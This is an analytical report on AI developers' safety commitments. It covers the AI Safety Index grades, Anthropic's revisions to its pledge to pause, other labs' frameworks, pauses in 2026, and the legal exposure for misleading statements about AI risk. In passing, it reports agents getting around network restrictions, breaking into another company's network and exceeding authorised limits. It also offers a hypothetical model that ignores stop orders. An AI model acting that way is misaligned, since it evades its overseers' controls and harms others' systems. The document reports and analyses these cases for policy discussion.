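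The AI Safety Index rates companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies promised them. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside researchers and advocates then graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

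| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

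The letter grades make differences in score look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, since a C+ starts at 2.3 on the American scale that the index uses. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains and the domains count equally, raising three of those 42 marks by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. Because the individual grades are secret, readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

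Mistral objects that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argues that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that open models let outsiders check the work of a few powerful firms. The objection is partly fair for indicators such as whether a developer protects its safeguards from retraining by users. But Meta published a full safety framework while it was releasing open models, so openness doesn't explain why Mistral has none.

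Axios reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A reviewer who thinks extinction unlikely might have graded existential safety more generously; no company got above D+ in that category. The low scores may also partly reflect missing information, because the four companies at the bottom of the table were the only ones that did not answer the institute's survey, which let companies report practices they had not made public.

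The index gives companies credit for signing commitments such as those made in Seoul, so it is an imperfect test of whether they keep them. The institute does report, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

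Anthropic's pledge is the easiest to track, because the company keeps its old policies online with the changes marked. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. It promised in bold type to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever it could build models before it could put the required safeguards in place.

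Under its policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. One test used tasks a model would need to master to survive on its own, such as gathering money and navigating computer systems. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the next safety level. If the safeguards for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

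That was a fairly good commitment on the four points. The act was clear, the trigger was numerical and the pause would begin at once. Its weakness was visibility, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and promised to publish the results only "where possible".

Later versions changed both the promise and the exceptions to it.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exception |
|---|---|---|
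| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards lag behind a model's abilities | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training matches one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards | None needed, because the promise covers only these two cases |
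| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0; in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

Version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to delay anything if several developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, which is the situation in which a promise to pause would matter most. The two cases in which Anthropic still promises a delay apply only to models advanced enough to speed up research dramatically. Version 3.0 also drops the promise about finances.

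Anthropic says it changed the policy because of a collective action problem. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons. The thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. Governments had done less than the company hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company acting alone. Anthropic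 says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have gone against the policy's purpose.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so severe. The models of Dye and of Lyon and Maxwell predict this incentive to avoid disclosing bad news. A company that can report a danger without having to stop work may report it more honestly.

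In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments with the change, and that some now think no developer's promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought a real pause likely, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports. But they point out that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding, and that under the new policy it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They add that if collective action is the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

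Anthropic changed its commitments for future, more dangerous models, the area where it had promised the most under its old policy. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

### Who heard about the change?

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic emphasized its original commitment to pause, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

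Anthropic was less open about the exceptions in its policy. According to Williams and Freund, a broad exception that lets Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor is careless first appeared in version 2.0, in October 2024. The change log for that version describes eleven notable changes, but not this one. By version 2.2, the exception was in a footnote to a paragraph on how the policy may change.

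In a long public announcement of the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said it was separating what it would do alone from what it wanted the whole industry to do. The announcement doesn't contain the word "pause", and readers had to infer from the new structure, or learn elsewhere, that the company had withdrawn its best-known promise. But in a blog post that Williams and Freund quote, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also confirmed the change to Business Insider and cited "heightened competition". So the company disclosed the withdrawal but gave it less prominence than the promise.

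### How three other developers revised theirs

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained critical. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change publicly. The Future of Life Institute objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers.

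In its May 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep a model below the danger level, if the model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In a February 2025 revision, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It later extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company.

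In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have since weakened their pledges, but credits it with giving a more detailed account of how things could go wrong and adding provisions on loss of control.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added sabotage by AI systems to its list of dangers and removed radiological and nuclear risks, as Williams and Freund note. All four companies now promise less about pausing on their own. Anthropic's original policy had ruled out, in a footnote, judging a model's risk by comparing it with other companies' models, because such comparisons could start a race to the bottom.

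### Learning or retreat?

A company that never revised its framework would be applying rules written for chatbots to agents that can break into other companies' networks. Some of Anthropic's revisions seem to reflect what it learned from using its framework. In 2024 it began testing every six months instead of every three, because frequent tests were taking up time its staff could have spent developing better ones. It also discovered that its biological thresholds were ambiguous, which it could hardly have learned without trying to apply them.

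Competition is a different kind of reason, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals and that some might be careless. Its first policy was meant to hold under that pressure, except in an extreme emergency. The company seems to have learned since then that keeping its promise would be more of a burden than it expected and that governments would not help. Those may be sound reasons to give up the promise, but the company still retreated from it.

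Timing helps tell the two apart, because a revision made just before a promise takes effect deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead. The 2023 policy promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dropped that rule as needlessly complex. In May, the company applied third-level safeguards to a model for the first time. Just before they took effect that month, it narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that few people could carry out such a theft and that it would add little to the risk.

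Anthropic replaced the pledge with Risk Reports, which are easier to check but do not stop anything. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two changes since February to the definition of "highly capable", a term the company says has been hard to define. In the same months, the trust that helps govern Anthropic gained the power to approve the outside reviewers, but the company no longer has to show the full reports to all regular staff, only to at least 200 employees.

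### Pauses that companies carried out

Companies also stopped or delayed work in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development at that level, so by the company's own account it kept its commitment.

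OpenAI went further than that rule required. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it paused most other work with its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

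Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and also gave up a contract with the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic kept those two limits, but like several other developers, it had earlier dropped a ban on military uses and begun seeking such uses.

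These decisions are better evidence than another published promise that companies take the risks seriously, because a rival could use the delay to catch up. They are weaker evidence that commitments constrain what companies do. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when regulators and customers were watching closely, and most of its pauses did not fulfill an earlier promise. Such decisions are also hard to verify, because outsiders can see that a model has not gone on sale but have to take a company's word that it has stopped training one.

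The pauses are also relevant to the argument that a company cannot safely stop alone. By summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Within months, both companies had held back work without any such agreement. Their delays lasted weeks, so they do not refute the claim that a developer pausing alone for years would fall behind. But a company could evidently promise a short pause on its own and keep to it.

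## Is warning of catastrophe a form of marketing?

Since at least 2023, critics have argued that AI companies benefit from warning of catastrophe, though they disagree about how. Warnings might attract customers, distract regulators, hold back competitors or keep audiences with opposing views content. Evidence against one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

### Danger as an advertisement

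In March 2023 Sam Altman said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology OpenAI was selling. In *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), the columnist Brian Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling the public that his own product worried him, and answered that apocalyptic warnings suited the company's marketing. The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the habit "doom trolling" and wants developers to explain the benefits of their tools and justify the costs, as ordinary companies do.

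The argument that these warnings are marketing assumes that people take a product's danger as a sign of its power, that they want the power more than they fear the danger, and that the company exaggerates both. Brian Phillips, quoted in ayjay (2026), applies this to investors. Ford doesn't launch a pickup truck by describing how lethal it will be on the road, he writes, but an AI company has to justify a trillion-dollar valuation, and it couldn't do that by presenting its product as a slightly faulty convenience. Investors can also ignore the worst case, since their losses won't matter if the world ends.

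Critics can spread the same exaggeration. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for this in 2021. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His warning assumed that the software can read emotions, which its makers claim and many scientists doubt. A ban based on that fear would also not help a job applicant whom the same software had misjudged.

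Criticism of a technology is "criti-hype", meaning that it repeats the seller's exaggerated claims, only if the technology can't do what the critic fears. An activist who accuses Anthropic of building a machine that could overpower governments may be repeating the company's best sales pitch, but the accusation is hype only if the machine couldn't do that. Warnings about emotion recognition can be hype because the science behind it is weak. Warnings about AI hacking are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July 2026.

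If warnings of extinction were good marketing, other technology companies should use them too. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this around December 2024 in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all had gained from the AI boom. Lovely collected what their leaders had said about extinction and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of such a firm to state explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Most of the others dismissed the danger or avoided the subject:

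- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

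The record has exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google once named losing control of the technology as a possible downside, Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and a reader of Lovely's article found an interview in which Nadella said runaway AI would be "a real problem". Still, the compilation is strong evidence that warning of catastrophe is not a strategy shared by the whole industry.

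The example of Apple and Amazon is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple and Amazon had profitable businesses and cautious customers to protect, while a young company with large losses had to persuade investors that it might transform the world. Frightening talk could help such a company even if it would hurt an established one. Lovely replies that OpenAI and Anthropic had toned down their warnings as they grew. By 2024 Altman was predicting "the best world ever", and Dario Amodei had written a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist. But both men returned to warning of the dangers in 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares. That timing fits the marketing theory better, although the security incidents of that summer also gave them new reasons to worry.

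Some founders warned of catastrophe before their AI company had anything to sell. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman published a similar warning in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. These statements weren't entirely free of self-interest, since a frightening cause may help to recruit engineers, but they can't have been advertisements for a chatbot that did not exist. They are good evidence of what the two men believed at the time, though weaker evidence of their reasons for repeating the warning now.

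### Attention taken from present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, published a different accusation in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins with the American cigarette executives who agreed in 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to talk about what their systems might do one day so that politicians spend less time on discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that researchers have already documented.

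Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on training new models, but none of them stopped training. Europe was then negotiating its AI Act, which covered many present harms. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But in September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning of extinction in a speech and praised the voluntary commitments companies had made in Washington. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the act.

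This sequence shows that the warnings reached politicians, but not that they caused the weakening of the law or that executives planned the effect. Industry had other reasons to want a weaker law. Kayser-Bril has no internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies, and he thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than agreed on the story in secret. The Future of Life Institute organised the March letter and has since campaigned to ban superintelligence, so the companies did not invent the message.

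He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe, and he takes AI companies' open warnings as a sign of cunning. But companies usually play down a danger because admitting it invites regulation and frightens the public, so a company that admits it anyway may believe what it is saying.

Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees the warnings as both advertising and distraction. She describes them as "unsubstantiated claims of power" that also draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The warnings could have both effects even if companies planned neither.

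Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic harm and which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. If companies wanted to steer lawmakers towards distant dangers, they should have welcomed such a law. The MIT study of large companies' public documents also found that developers acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment, although its sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

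However, newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so warnings of catastrophe may draw attention away from other AI risks even if no company intended this. A legislature can pass laws on both biased hiring software and biological weapons, but the sequence of events in Europe is too little evidence to tell whether a law on weapons makes one on hiring software less likely.

### Rules that burden rivals

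On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into writing rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

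The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in staff and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. The large company might support the law even if it made nobody safer.

However, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, whose thresholds for computing power and revenue exclude most startups. For a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold, the same $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue. Such a law is a poor way to hinder startups. It could still slow a rival about to cross the thresholds, and a company might support a narrow law in the hope of a broader one, so the exemption doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

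Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. In a passage reproduced by 404 Media, Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark called Sacks's accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

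The episode is evidence that warnings can hurt the company that issues them. Anthropic sells to a government whose senior adviser on AI was now attacking it in public, and Lee (2025) described frustration that had been building for months in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his post. Warnings also create legal risk, because people injured by a product can use an executive's earlier warning to help prove that the company foresaw the harm.

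At least one competitor expected warnings to hurt the industry. Lovely recounts a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his talk of extinction. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If he was right about how lawmakers would react, the warnings would have burdened both Facebook and any AI company that Musk went on to found.

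### Pleasing both sides

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have no settled message. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (June 2026), it argued that they make vague statements about risk for people who are worried and vague statements about progress for investors and enthusiasts, so each audience hears that the company shares its priorities without the company committing to anything.

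One of ControlAI's examples is OpenAI's record on state law. The company spent 2025 trying to get federal rules that would override state laws, then in spring 2026 endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. ControlAI compares this to the oil industry's defence of leaded petrol, arguing that a lobbyist who looks worried and promises to act responsibly does better than one who denies the harm.

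The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* makes a similar argument based on timing. Anthropic filed its draft prospectus on 1 June, published an essay about losing control of AI later that week, and released its most capable public model the week after. On 8 June, OpenAI filed for a share sale and proposed an international body that could slow AI development. The article describes the warnings as a possible form of reputational insurance, since a company loses nothing by publishing them and can later say that it warned everyone.

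A person can be excited about medicines that AI might discover and also afraid of losing control of AI. They will naturally discuss the medicines with doctors and the control problem with security officials. This is duplicitous only if it would mislead one of the audiences. AI companies also publish so often that almost any warning will appear within days of a new product.

ControlAI's accusation is easier to test than the others because it included a prediction that "little will change in terms of actions". Within months, both companies had delayed or paused some training. The delays lasted weeks and mostly followed incidents rather than essays. ControlAI was wrong if it meant that the companies would not slow down at all, but it has been right so far that they would keep their goal of building superintelligence.

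### One essay and its readers

This argument began with *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. In it, Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued that AI may soon be able to design and build its own successors. In the most quoted sentence, they wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI.

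Anthropic argued that a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but could make everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up, so it wanted any pause to be international and verifiable. If a verification system existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" when other leading developers verifiably did. A company could stop alone immediately, but in Anthropic's view that "accomplishes much less", because it would only change who was in front.

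The essay therefore supports building the means to pause, but does not ask anyone to pause now. Many news organisations missed this. Isidore's (2026) story for CNN's wire service, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, ran with a headline that included the words Anthropic "calls for global freeze on development". Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". The Next Web quoted the phrase "slowdown or pause" as what Anthropic was calling for. Those words appear in the essay, but in sentences about what a slowdown or pause would require.

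Other reporters avoided this mistake. Quartz (2026) described a call for a mechanism that would allow a pause, and Scientific American quoted the full sentence about the option to pause. The mistake made Anthropic look bolder than it had been. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode called the coverage "a lot of free marketing" for a company about to sell shares.

ControlAI corrected the headlines but then quoted selectively itself. It used Clark's interview with Anderson Cooper of CNN to show that he avoided hard questions. A reader replied to the article with a longer transcript, and Isidore's report confirms parts of the transcript.

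| Cooper's question | ControlAI's account of the answer | What else Clark said |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk? | Clark "sidestepped" loss of control and compared AI to "hundreds or thousands of new colleagues" arriving in a newsroom | The challenge is how to "maintain control over fleets of scientists" that are larger and faster than any before |
| Should the industry slow or pause? | "We're going to keep building it" | The industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and might one day want to take its foot off the gas |

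ControlAI's account of the first question is wrong, because Clark did turn the conversation towards trust and verification but finished on the problem of control. Its account of the second is literally accurate, because it wrote that his answer "opened" with those words. But leaving out the rest made him sound as though he had rejected slowing down. This resembles the selective disclosure that Lyon and Maxwell describe, except that ControlAI left out information favourable to someone else. The group had its own reason to make Clark look evasive, since its article ends by asking readers to help get superintelligence banned.

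The longer transcript doesn't support the headlines. Clark said that Anthropic would keep building, and he spoke of braking at "some point in the future". MyJoyOnline reports that he told the BBC much the same. ControlAI's main claim, that Anthropic had not called for a pause, is correct.

Its charge of vagueness is half right. Anthropic was specific about the conditions for a pause and about why a pause is hard to verify, but it did not say what would trigger one, although it wrote that a credible pause must have a trigger. It also promised to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies "in the coming months" and to publish the results. That is much less than a promise to stop, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps it.

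The charge of advertising fits the essay better than ControlAI's charge does, because much of the essay describes how good Claude is. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. On a test of speeding up a training program, Anthropic's best model made it run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. A software company could read these figures as a reason to subscribe just as easily as a warning.

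Anthropic also published facts that an advertiser would probably have left out. It wrote that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that a celebrated result in which AI agents beat two human researchers did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In another test, its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time at 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. According to a footnote, at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The essay is both a research report and a flattering account of a product, but readers can use the footnotes to correct for that bias.

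### Telling sincerity from strategy

An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Northfield, the invented developer, sincerely fears a catastrophe and a 50% chance that it only finds the subject useful. The table shows how each of three observations, taken alone, should change that opinion. The probabilities are also invented.

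| What Northfield does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a general warning before a share sale | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Pauses training after a public scandal | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Pauses training when nobody has asked it to | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The last column is the chance if sincere divided by the sum of the two chances, which works because the starting odds are even. The warning is almost no evidence of sincerity, since Northfield would probably issue it whether sincere or not. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 mostly resemble the second row. Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Amodei said no incident had prompted, is closer to the third, although Anthropic also had a share sale and a reputation for caution to consider.

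The kind of danger a company describes is also evidence of its motives. A marketer would choose dangers that make a model seem powerful, such as the ability to outwit an army, over dangers that make it seem poorly built, such as deleting a customer's files. If a company publishes both, marketing is a less likely explanation. Executives' private statements would also help show whether their public warnings are sincere. An employee at one of the leading developers, who had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely they thought the concern was usually genuine. One anonymous insider's account is weak evidence, and court records or leaked messages would be better.

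None of this works well if both explanations are true, and they often may be. Someone who believes that AI will soon outperform people at everything has a reason to fear it and a reason to found a company that builds it. Investors find the same belief persuasive, so people who hold it are more likely to raise the money and end up in charge. No one has to be dishonest for this to happen. In its charitable reading of the warnings, The Next Web similarly suggests that a developer might want binding rules both because it is afraid and because the rules would bind its competitors.

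Incentives can also shape what people believe. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that well-informed people have incentives to predict disaster, which would help explain why they hold fears its writer considers unrealistic. An executive whose warnings bring attention and influence may grow more convinced of them. An executive whose bonus depends on the product being safe may likewise grow more convinced that it is, so Huang's confidence deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's alarm.

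### Motive and truth

A warning can be self-serving and still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. Newport also claims that developers can build very useful AI products without any fear of massive harm, which requires evidence about the technology as well as about companies' motives. He wants companies to affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage, but the people who worry about misalignment do not suspect them of intending it.

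A company's motive matters most when it offers only its word. If Amodei gives a probability of disaster without giving reasons, listeners have to decide how far to trust him, and his financial interest is relevant to that decision. But others can judge the result of an experiment they can repeat, even if they don't know why Anthropic published it.

The views of people with no AI product to sell can partly test whether these warnings are marketing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Bengio had stayed out of the large technology companies. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit behind the statement, said at the time that many researchers expressed such concerns privately. It also quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research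 institute critical of the industry, who dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype". That phrase hardly describes Bengio's position, though he and other respected scientists could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk.

The published arguments for existential risk from AI have drawn serious criticism on their merits. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, with at least two of them reading each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that assumed it would become conscious. Few of the papers covered who owns the infrastructure or how institutions might respond. The reviewers recommend that regulators pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and governments use AI today.

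They ran their search in September 2024, before much of the recent evidence about how AI agents behave, and left out the blogs, books and commentaries where, as they note, most of the debate takes place. Weak papers also fail to establish the danger without showing that it is small. Still, this sort of criticism could show that a warning is unfounded, whether the warning comes from a frightened scientist or a company with shares to sell.

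## When is a misleading statement about AI risk unlawful, and does compulsory disclosure help?

A court can often find a statement misleading without deciding why the company made it. Much depends on who was likely to rely on the statement, because the legal protections for investors, customers and the general public differ in what someone must prove and what the company can lose.

Another invented statement by Northfield shows the differences: "We tested whether Harbor obeys orders to stop. In 200 simulated office tasks, it did so 198 times." The statement is true, but Northfield has told nobody outside the company about a second test, in which Harbor operated a simulated power station and ignored 30 of 100 stop orders. Suppose Northfield sells Harbor to offices and electricity companies, has annual revenue above $500 million and has just sold shares to the public.

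### Investors

American securities law treats half-truths much more harshly than silence. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, a company may not omit a material fact if the omission makes its own statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate that part of the rule. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert. Northfield's statement resembles the second child's half-truth, because it mentioned stop orders but left out the worse result.

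The omitted test must also be material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) trace the reasonable-investor standard for materiality to a 1976 Supreme Court decision. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 30% failure rate would probably matter to Northfield's investors, because its customers include electricity companies. If Northfield sold only to offices, its lawyers could argue that the omitted test was irrelevant to the business.

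Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material falsehood or misleading omission in a prospectus even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The 1995 law that protects forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares.

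A risk warning can also be a half-truth. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users of its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Northfield's earlier warning that its models "may" fail to follow instructions could lead to a similar claim.

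Most statements about superintelligence are opinions, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The US government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors sued as well. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

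Northfield could therefore say "We believe Harbor is safe for industrial use" if its staff had studied the question and thought so. It would risk liability if nobody had tested Harbor outside an office, or if its safety team had advised against the release. The Court also held that investors shouldn't expect every fact to support an opinion, so Northfield would not have to mention one engineer who disagreed. By the same reasoning, it is hard to sue a chief executive just because their 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe was wrong. The legal risk is greater if the executive had read an internal study that gave a much higher figure.

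Courts also reject many lawsuits over "puffery", praise too vague for an investor to rely on. "We care deeply about safety" would usually qualify. Anthropic's claim to have the "strongest safeguards" is harder to classify, because someone could in principle compare safeguards. Whether a statement is puffery also depends on context. The mining company Massey Energy repeatedly cited its safety record to investors before an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010. A federal court refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit on the ground that these statements were puffery, and the case later settled for $265 million.

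The SEC's own AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their technology could do.

| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
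| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (2025) | Its software removed the need for people to take orders | People helped with most orders | None, partly because it cooperated |
| Nate, a shopping app (2025) | Its AI completed purchases by itself | Contract workers completed them by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder |

All four cases involved a present fact that investigators could check against company records. A company's claim that understates the chance of losing control of a future model is much harder to disprove. Private lawsuits are also increasing. Strauss and colleagues report 7 securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 up to the autumn, a less clear increase than the "near exponential" growth they describe.

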